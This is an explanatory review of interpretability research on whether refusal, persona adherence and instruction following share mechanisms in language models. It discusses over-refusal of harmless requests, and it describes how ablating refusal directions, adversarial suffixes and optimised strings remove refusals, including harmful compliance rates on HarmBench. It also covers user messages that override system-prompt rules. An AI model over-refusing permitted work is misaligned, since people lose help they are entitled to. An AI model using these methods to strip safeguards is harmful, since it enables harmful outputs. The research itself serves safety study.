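# Shared internal mechanisms behind different kinds of rule adherence in language models

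## What would it mean for different kinds of rule-following to share a mechanism?

Chat models are language models trained further to hold a conversation, and much of that training concerns rules. A chat model declines certain requests, keeps up a character if assigned one, and follows instructions about the form of its answers. These are all kinds of rule adherence, which means any behaviour in which a model keeps to a constraint. Whether they depend on the same mechanism inside the model is a question for interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The answer matters because developers edit these behaviours. If a developer weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests by changing a component that also keeps the model in its assigned role, the model will keep to that role less reliably too.

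Studying shared mechanisms requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models that have roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

### Three kinds of rule

Refusal is the best-studied kind of rule-following. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction. The model answered that it could not create content that defames anyone. A rule like this need not appear in the conversation, because safety training has already built it into the model.

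A persona constraint appears in the text the model is given. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the term for a role or identity assigned by the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation, usually from the developer. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had models play characters such as "Lestat de Lioncourt, a vampire". To follow that constraint, a model must answer in Lestat's style, with Lestat's knowledge, and without mentioning that it is a language model.

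A format rule that the user contradicts is a revealing test of the third kind of rule-following, obeying an instruction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that demanded plain English and forbade JSON, a structured format meant for computer programs. The user then said that the system instructions had changed and asked for a JSON-only answer to "What is machine learning?" The model returned JSON, although it should have answered in plain English under the instruction hierarchy, the intended order of authority in which the system prompt outranks the user.

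The categories overlap. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) graded how fully models took on a role. Their lowest grade, "no role-playing", included answers in which the model refused the role, so a single response can be both a refusal and a failed persona. In the format conflicts, which were over things like bullet points, Llama-3.1-8B opened 6.9% of its answers with refusal-style language. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also note that training a model to respect the hierarchy tends to raise its refusal rate, and they suspect the two are somewhat entangled internally.

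Behaviour alone cannot settle that suspicion. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models (six open ones of 4 to 49 billion parameters, plus Google's Gemini-2.5-flash) in dialogues of over 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, persona fidelity fell and refusal of unsafe requests rose, both moving toward the levels measured without a persona. The persona's influence may have weakened, causing refusals to rise. Or long conversations may weaken personas and increase caution through separate mechanisms. Both explanations would produce the same curves, so telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

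### Reading and editing activations

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it:

h_next = h + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention heads carry information between tokens. MLP blocks then read the residual stream, including what attention has written to it, and process each token's vector separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each token's residual stream vector, h, has 4,096 entries. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a common coordinate system for all the components that write to it. That common system makes it possible to compare findings about refusal with findings about personas. All behaviours use the residual stream, so sharing a mechanism has to mean more than sharing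 the stream.

Most experiments assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property of interest corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for its weak form (some features are linear) than for its strong form (all of them are). They also discuss superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Features must therefore overlap, so an edit aimed at one can disturb others that overlap with it.

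The usual way to find a direction is difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, and subtract the average activations:

v = μ_A − μ_B, where μ_A = (1/|A|) Σ h(x) over the prompts x in A, and likewise for B

If A contains requests the model refuses and B contains requests it answers, v is a refusal direction. If the prompts in A call for a character trait and those in B call for its opposite, v is a persona vector. Two standard edits use v. Steering adds a multiple of v to h while the model writes, replacing h with h + αv. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. When Arditi and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 7B IT with its refusal direction and asked for the benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

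A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers train it to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to obey the system prompt.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break activations down more finely. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Each latent has its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers can switch one off and convert the result back into an ordinary activation.

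A circuit, finally, is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching: copy one component's activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not, and see whether the behaviour comes along. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, grade a circuit C by its faithfulness,

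(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures the behaviour, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with none of the circuit active. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, 8 to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect of steering refusal.

### What editing one direction does to another

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions. Let r = (1, 0, 0) be a refusal direction, p = (0.3, 0.954, 0) a persona direction, and h = (4, 2, 1) the activation at some token. Both directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) is just r·p = 0.3. Before any edit, the component of h along p is

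h·p = 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.954 = 3.108

Ablating r turns h into (0, 2, 1), and the component along p falls to 1.908. The drop is 1.2, which equals (h·r)(r·p) = 4 × 0.3.

Ablating r cut the persona component by 39%, even though the cosine between r and p was only 0.3, because h happened to lie mostly along r. The drop would have been 0.15 if h·r had been 0.5, and ablating r would have strengthened the persona component if r·p had been negative. So a cosine on its own does not predict the size of a side effect. It is also a stretch to call this kind of side effect a shared mechanism, since ablating r removed part of the persona component only because the two directions overlap.

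If r and p are perpendicular, the product is zero and ablating r leaves h·p unchanged. But this holds only at the point of the edit, because later layers compute non-linear functions of h and can read from one direction and write to another. For example, q = (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to r, but a neuron in the next layer could compute max(0, h·r − 1) and add the result along q. With h = (4, 2, 1), the neuron outputs 3, so the component along q rises from 2 to 5. If r is ablated first, the neuron outputs 0 and the component stays at 2, three units lower than it would be without the ablation.

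Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in real models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B for a second direction that controls refusal, constrained to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they ablated each direction in turn on 128 harmful instructions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer under study. They found refusal directions that nearly meet this standard.

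Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the chance level, which is close to zero in 4,096 dimensions because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so for a random one each squared entry averages 1/4,096. The cosine between a random unit vector and any fixed direction behaves like one such entry (the axes can be rotated until the fixed direction is one of them), so its typical size is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B. A random direction had cosines of 0.012 with a "compliant" persona direction and 0.015 with the refusal direction. The cosine between persona and refusal was −0.180, which they accurately describe as approximately orthogonal, but its magnitude is more than eleven times the chance level.

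A cosine above chance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because the directions researchers compare are not random. They are often differences in means that subtract the same average over ordinary prompts. If a, b and c are unrelated averages, equally scattered around a common centre, the cosine between a − c and b − c is near 0.5 purely because c appears in both.

### Five tests of sharing

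Evidence that two behaviours share a mechanism comes in roughly five grades. The easiest to obtain is similar directions, where researchers find a direction in the model's activations for each behaviour and compute the cosine between them. A value well above what chance and a common baseline would give shows that the two contrasts shift the activations in partly the same way. It does not show that the model uses either direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B-IT and got typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Most of those directions use the same pool of benign prompts as a baseline, so 0.5 does not mean "half shared". The researchers took these values as a sign that the directions differ, which is the safer conclusion. Low cosines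 are also hard to interpret. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to find the direction that separates "followed the system" from "followed the user" in Llama-3.1-8B, and the average cosines between the three results, ignoring sign, were 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296. Since three directions for the same outcome can have cosines this low, a low cosine between refusal and persona is weak evidence that they are separate.

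A probe that transfers is somewhat better evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, researchers could train a probe to tell refusals from compliant answers, then test it on whether a model stays in character. Success would mean that information about both is in the same place in the same form. But the probe may rely on something superficial. In the format conflicts, a classifier given only the type of constraint and how the prompts worded it, with no activations, predicted the winner with 0.80 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes). The best probe reached 0.97, so the activations added only 17 points. The model also may not act on the information that a probe can read. On four of the conflicts, adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156, and introduced refusals and repetition.

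The first causal test is to steer one behaviour and see whether another changes. If adding a refusal direction makes a model drop its vampire persona, the steering affects whatever maintains the persona. However, steering too hard breaks the model, and incoherent text can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. In one of the runs by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the automatic checker scored obedience at 0.276 while 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Comparing the result with a random direction of the same size, and checking that the text is still coherent, guards against this. A harder problem to remove is that steering can succeed from many starting points if they all feed into the same later stage. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions give comparable control over safety refusals, and Joad and colleagues found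 that all 11 of their directions increased refusal in nearly the same way, on both harmful and benign prompts. Successful steering therefore shows that a route exists, but not whether the model normally uses it.

Ablation comes closer to that. If ablating one behaviour's direction also removes another behaviour, that shows the second depended on something the model was already representing. The comparison has to include a random direction, as Zhong and Li do, and an unrelated skill, since an edit that harms the model in general will also harm rule adherence. As in the vector example, the loss may also reflect only overlap between the directions. A null result is ambiguous too, because the second behaviour may never have relied on the direction, or the model may have another way to produce it. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals, those refusals collapsed,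 but the models still declined about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so something else was producing the remaining refusals. It helps to ablate each behaviour's direction and test the other behaviour, because the dependence may run only one way.

The strongest evidence that two behaviours share a mechanism comes from locating a component for one behaviour, showing by patching that the effect passes through it, and then showing the same for the other behaviour. Cheng and colleagues provide a good template, though all their vectors concern refusal. They made three steering vectors by different methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%. The circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the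 size recovered under 10%. Low cosine similarity between vectors therefore doesn't establish that they work through different mechanisms.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that an MLP block holds many features, so two tasks can both include the block in their circuits while using different features. Its search for components common to a set of tasks in Llama-3.2-3B found 17, of which 14 were whole MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text and so seems to serve a general function. Sun and colleagues add that a component can look decisive in patching when it only collects a signal that earlier components produced. Convincing evidence of a shared mechanism would therefore show that different kinds of rule-following use the same latent or direction inside a component, and that tasks unrelated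 to rules do not need it.

### Four candidate answers

One possibility is that a single direction or component represents that a constraint applies and makes the model follow it, whatever the constraint is. Ablating it should then weaken refusals, personas and adherence to format rules together. Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction mediates refusal in 13 chat models, which makes this a natural hypothesis, but their finding concerns only one kind of rule.

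Another possibility is that the persona governs the rest. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, refusing and following instructions are things the Assistant does, and a model that shifts to another character may stop doing them. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, a direction from the average role-played character to the default assistant, is one way to measure such a shift. If the persona governs the rest, changing it should change refusal and obedience, while editing refusal should leave the persona mostly unchanged. It is unclear how complete this account is. Anthropic's *persona selection model* announcement raises the possibility that later training also gives models goals that do not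 belong to any persona, and that longer training of this sort will make them less persona-like.

The mechanisms could also be separate. Editing the mechanism behind one behaviour would then change that behaviour and affect the others no more than a random edit of the same size. Separate mechanisms could still share many lower-level components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text and contribute to many tasks. Refusal and role-play could both use induction heads without sharing anything specific to rules.

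The last possibility is that different kinds of rule-following share some parts of a mechanism and each adds parts of its own. Joad and colleagues describe refusal this way, with a core of SAE latents that recurs across types of refusal and a long tail of others specific to a domain or style. The same structure may or may not extend to personas and format rules. If it does, probes trained on one behaviour should transfer imperfectly to another, and ablations that target one should weaken the other without abolishing it. Almost any mixed finding would fit this account, so it is informative only if someone specifies how much of each effect depends on the shared part.

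## Is refusal itself a single mechanism?

A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, because the model cannot do it, or because it is too vague to answer. It helps to know whether these refusals share a mechanism before asking whether they share one with personas and instructions. The best-known result on refusal, from 2024, suggests that it depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Later experiments fit an account in which different kinds of refusal start in partly different ways but end in similar steps. In one model, an edit that removed nearly all safety refusals left three quarters of the other kinds in place.

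### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from publicly available safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For every layer and each of these tokens, they took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gave them many candidate directions.

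To choose one, they tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind. Chat models begin their refusals with a few stock words, so the researchers measured the probability of those words instead of generating full answers. Ablating the chosen direction had to lower that probability on harmful instructions while leaving the model's predictions on harmless ones almost unchanged. Adding the direction had to make refusal likely on harmless instructions. They excluded the last layers because ablation there might have suppressed only the opening word "I".

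The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, and ablating the direction lowered their refusal rates. On 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction produced refusals. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. They left open what it represents but suggested that it might be harm or danger.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" includes results that qualify its claim that this direction is necessary for refusal. The paper also tests models with the direction ablated on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them. With its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, the figure was 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt therefore activated something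 other than the ablated direction that kept these models from complying. Qwen 7B, however, answered about 75% of the requests even with Llama 2's system prompt. In the Llama 2 models, at least, a written rule can apparently prevent a harmful answer without the refusal direction. This is an early sign that safety refusals and obedience to a system prompt are partly separate.

The direction also tracks refusal when nobody edits the activations. Some seemingly meaningless strings, called adversarial suffixes, stop a model from refusing when added to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues tested one on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. Without the suffix, the activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length made little difference. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to roughly the level of harmless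 instructions. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This is only one suffix and one small model, but it suggests that the direction is part of how the model normally refuses.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of that evidence concerns harmful requests. Joad and colleagues tested whether the result extends to other reasons for refusing in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. They assembled 11 categories of requests from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy: two sets of generally harmful requests, plus hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that are ill-posed for a language model because they presuppose that it is human, exceed its abilities, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. The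 last category comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to annihilate bed bugs.

The direction for each category is the difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they vary widely. The cosine is 0.917 between hate speech and crime, and −0.062 between incomplete requests and XSTest. Sampling noise does not explain the low values, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The directions fall into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for ill-posed requests.

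Ten of the 11 directions share a baseline, but this does not fully explain the pattern. The XSTest direction uses its own benign prompts, and its cosines range from 0.39 to 0.72 with the six safety categories but only from −0.06 to 0.24 with the four ill-posed ones. Safety refusals are therefore similar even without a common baseline, and they show little sign of similarity to refusals in the ill-posed categories.

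The directions also did not simply follow the subject of the prompts. Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite each category's requests to keep their topics but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities and rebuilt the direction, steering Gemma with it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had smaller effects or none.

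Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also makes it harder to treat refusal as a single mechanism. The researchers compared two directions in Gemma, one from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, and the other from answered harmless requests to refused harmless ones. If both tracked only refusal, they should be similar, especially since they share a baseline, but their cosine similarity was about 0.1. The first direction may largely reflect harm, which varies with refusal in the usual prompt sets. But the over-refusal direction is hard to estimate, since estimates from two different datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.15.

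### One control, or a ceiling?

Although the directions differ, steering with them had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unedited model refused 50% of each. Under strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made Llama refuse only 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the benign ones, and had no clear effect in Qwen. The researchers describe the directions as one shared control that changes how often the model refuses but not how well it separates harmful from benign requests.

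At full strength, steering that makes a model refuse almost everything produces refusal and over-refusal rates near 100% however it works, so similar rates are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Weaker steering is more informative: at 30% of full strength, the four ill-posed directions gave Gemma over-refusal rates of 38 to 40%, while the seven others gave 56 to 82%. All 11 raised refusal of harmful prompts above 90%, so the two groups differed mainly in how many benign prompts they also made Gemma refuse.

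Differences are easier to see in Llama, because weak steering kept both rates well below 100%. At 40% of full strength, the crime direction raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44 to 60% and over-refusal from 26 to 31%. The direction for incomplete requests barely changed refusal of harmful prompts, from 44 to 46%, and raised over-refusal from 26 to 30%. These starting rates are not 50%, so the weaker tests seem to have used a different mix of prompts. With 100 prompts of each type, gaps of a few points mean little, but the 14-point gap between 60 and 46% is harder to attribute to chance.

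Some of this variation is probably just a difference in strength. If one direction must be added at twice the strength of another to have the same effect, their curves might coincide after rescaling, and that would support a common final step. A better test would be to adjust each direction's strength until the model refuses, for example, half of the prompts, then check whether it refuses the same ones each time. Overlap between these sets would point to a common decision, which two refusal rates near 100% cannot show.

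The wording of the refusals shows that the directions stay distinct even at full strength. On 25 harmful prompts, steering Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human produced refusals that all cited the model's limitations. Asked how to steal from an old lady, for example, it replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. Under most of the safety directions, Gemma mainly cited harm or illegality. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat it as human most often produced safety-style refusals. At least in Gemma, then, these directions do more than switch the model between answering and refusing.

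Circuits provide the better evidence for a common final stage. Cheng and colleagues found that three dissimilar steering vectors for refusal worked through circuits that overlapped by about 90%. A refusal rate near its maximum cannot explain that overlap. However, their experiment did not compare different reasons for refusing, so it does not establish that refusals based on harm and refusals based on inability use the same circuit.

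### What ablation removes

Ablation should separate the categories better, since it tests which refusals depend on a direction. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 categories, ablated each direction separately, and measured the percentage of baseline refusals that disappeared.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
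| General harm (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Professional advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treats the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Incomplete | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Indeterminate | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
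| Mixed, as labelled in the main text | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The table, taken at face value, shows that a direction from one category mostly transfers poorly, while a direction from all 11 together captures something they share. Joad and colleagues conclude this and call the common part a shared refusal core.

Their appendix weakens the argument. It reports five directions for each model that actually draw equally on all 11 categories, and on average these removed 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. The 87.1% for Qwen matches the result for a direction from WildGuardMix alone. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the results for the best of five directions from prompts the researchers had selected for clear-cut refusals. The bottom row therefore combines different methods, and its high values come as much from prompt selection as from mixing categories.

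The appendix also helps explain a second discrepancy. According to the main text, ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, but in the table's first row, ablating the WildGuardMix direction removes only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals. There appear to be two safety directions. The one in the first row comes from a sample of WildGuardMix prompts that represents that category. The other comes from a separate, fixed set of prompts from the same dataset, and ablating it removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 60.5% in Llama and 75.8% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues do not specify which direction their claim about collapse refers to, but the second is more likely. In Gemma, ablating it removed 95.7% of refusals in the safety and content-policy cluster and 25.0% in the ill-posed one. The tests behind the claim show a similar, milder imbalance, with Gemma still refusing 0 to 15% of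 requests in the safety and XSTest categories and 34 to 45% in the ill-posed ones.

So the effect of ablation can differ greatly between two averages over prompts from one dataset, from 1.8% to 75.8% in Gemma. This weakens the table as evidence of separate mechanisms. Ablating Gemma's hate-speech direction changed only about one in 160 refusals in the safety and content-policy cluster, so it failed on hate speech too. When ablating a direction has little effect even in its own category, its poor transfer to other categories is weak evidence that the mechanisms are separate. Steering with the same direction made Gemma refuse every prompt, which shows that a direction can produce a behaviour without being what the behaviour normally depends on.

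The comparison between the two clusters is more useful because it uses a direction that works. The second WildGuardMix direction removed 95.7% of one cluster's refusals and 25.0% of the other's in Gemma, but 92.4% and 75.7% in Qwen. Safety refusals and refusals of ill-posed prompts therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma and largely shared ones in Qwen. Llama appears to fall in between, with 64.5% and 53.3%, but its numbers are the least reliable. The appendix describes the test prompts as ones that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may never have refused some of them.

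### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues then used SAEs to look for features that the categories have in common. They scored each latent j by how much more often it fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones:

Δ_j = (share of refused harmful prompts on which j fires) − (share of answered benign prompts on which j fires)

Steering Gemma with the average direction of each category's ten highest-scoring latents raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 71 and 100%, with a similar rise in over-refusal. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. The top latents could also largely reconstruct the original difference-in-means directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97.

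In Gemma, the shared core includes three separate latents that fire on requests for harmful content, requests that refer to missing material, and questions about the model's supposed body or past. The specialised tail includes latents for harassment, instructions on committing crimes, and requests to transcribe audio. Under this account, each refusal direction mixes shared and specialised features differently, but strong steering hides the differences because every mix contains enough of the core to produce a refusal.

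The size of the shared core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues took the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category and reported that between 878 and 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. That cannot be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer latents than that. Based on the smallest overlaps between pairs, the core has at most 731 to 787 latents. A core of that size would still be striking, since two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61.

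But such long lists may not measure similarity between refusals well. Most of the categories use the same benign prompts, which makes their lists more similar, just as it inflates their cosines. Many latents near the bottom of a list may also barely distinguish refused from answered prompts. And the overlaps don't track the cosines, as they should if the lists captured what makes refusals alike. At the layer where the researchers computed the directions, hate speech shares 936 latents with requests that treat the model as human (cosine 0.417), but only 771 with CoCoNot's harmful requests (cosine 0.876).

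The labels of the latents are ambiguous too. GPT-4 wrote them after seeing the 20 prompts that activated each latent most in a given dataset. It labeled latent 7137 "missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "malware and doxxing requests" on the crime data. The latent may have several unrelated functions, or it may fire on any request the model is going to decline, in which case GPT-4 simply described the topic of the prompts it saw. The second explanation would make it the kind of general refusal feature that the core is supposed to contain. Testing this would require ablating the latent in each category.

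A latent that fires on refusals need not cause them, either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits the refusal direction of a small instruction-tuned model into SAE latents. One latent, associated with words such as "sorry" and "oops", fired on 97% of refusals. Yet the refusals did not contain those words, and steering with the latent did not make answers begin with them. A different latent produces the first token of the refusal and has the causal effect. The division is rough because the SAE captured only about half of the activation variance, but it suggests that much of a refusal direction could consist of features that accompany the decision to refuse without causing it. Arditi and colleagues chose their directions by the probability of the opening words, which would favour a latent like the causal one.

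Refusals that open with the same words could have quite different triggers. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, separates refusing harmful requests from declining questions the model cannot answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* summarises the second process as a default in which the model abstains unless features for a recognised person or thing suppress the abstention, and hallucination results when that suppression goes wrong. Refusing harmful requests works the other way round, since a chat model answers most requests and something about a harmful one has to stop it. Editing the trigger for one kind of refusal could leave the other unchanged, while an edit near the output could affect both.

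### Several directions and hidden backups

Even refusals of harmful requests may involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues stopped relying on averages and searched for directions by optimisation, requiring each one to produce refusals when added, to prevent them when ablated, and to leave answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

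r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions. The directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,536 numbers in its residual stream, against 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter model, so it may have less room for separate directions.

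The cones passed both the steering and ablation tests, so one direction read in one place is not a good explanation for them. Steering alone would not have ruled this explanation out. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation lies far enough along one direction w. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w, and adding any of them would push the model toward refusal. Ablation is a harder test because, if an activation lies along w, ablating one of the five vectors removes only (1/√5)² = 20% of it, which would prevent a refusal only if the model was already near its threshold.

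A chain of steps is a more plausible alternative. If the model first represents one thing, then uses it to compute another, and then refuses, the two representations could be perpendicular, yet ablating either would prevent the refusal. Representational independence matters because, in such a chain, ablating the first direction would weaken the second in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that barely affected one another when ablated, although each new one had a weaker effect on refusal than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together removed more refusals than ablating any one alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that those directions, unlike the independent ones, are versions of one mechanism.

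The search was biased, however, because the example answers and refusals it used as targets came from the model itself, with the difference-in-means direction ablated or added. Every direction was therefore optimised to reproduce the effects of the original one, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that common targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find directions that ordinary text never activates. To address this, the researchers optimised strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions. In 36% of cases the strings stopped the model from refusing, about as often as ablating the direction did. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, although the optimised strings were unlike ordinary prompts.

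Redundancy may also explain why single edits give confusing results. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used SAEs to search Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT for small sets of latents whose ablation turned a refusal into an answer. They also modelled how the latents interact and found evidence of redundant latents that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. An analysis of normal refusals would miss these backups because they do not fire. Ablating the main latents would activate the backups, and the model might still refuse.

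Backups therefore make a null result from ablation ambiguous. Measuring the activations of known refusal latents after the ablation would help show whether a backup took over, since a backup should activate previously inactive latents.

### Where reasoning models refuse

Most of the experiments so far read the model's state just before it begins to answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so refusal can be determined at many more points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

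The answers depended on which reasoning chain they followed, which should not happen if the models decided before they began to reason. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all the answers to a prompt, but 0.108 among answers that followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. Part of that drop would occur by chance, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25. Individual prompts are more convincing. For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model wrote five chains and ten answers per chain. It always complied after two of the chains and always refused after the other three.

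For prompts like this one, the first sentence of the reasoning chain often settled the outcome in the DeepSeek Llama model. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations. They had a similar effect in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model. GPT-OSS-20B moved toward its decision more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, though the models also differ in size and safety training.

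The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity, which they take to suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. The difference in position could explain some of the dissimilarity, because the residual stream also represents what kind of text the model is processing, and the two directions came from different sets of examples.

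Ablating either direction made all four models comply more, but which direction had the larger effect depended on the model. On 24 prompts that every model normally refused, ablating the chain-of-thought direction in the DeepSeek Llama model gave an average compliance score of 0.888, against 0.294 for the end-of-prompt direction. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction had the slightly larger effect. Ablating it in GPT-OSS-20B also prevented 40% of the chains from finishing, and the researchers scored those as 0. Ablation was less reliable than in ordinary chat models and damaged general abilities more. A test of whether a persona affects refusal in a reasoning model would therefore need to examine both the end of the prompt and the chain of thought, since measuring only the first could miss a decision the model makes while it reasons.

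## What does the refusal decision respond to?

A request for help with fraud and an answer in a forbidden format share little except that neither is allowed. If a model refuses because it represents the request as wrong or impermissible in general, personas and format rules could depend on the same representation. They probably couldn't depend on it if the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful, since breaking a format rule usually harms nobody. The evidence leans toward the harm explanation, but the best causal test covers only one model, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal seems to depend on broader moral content too.

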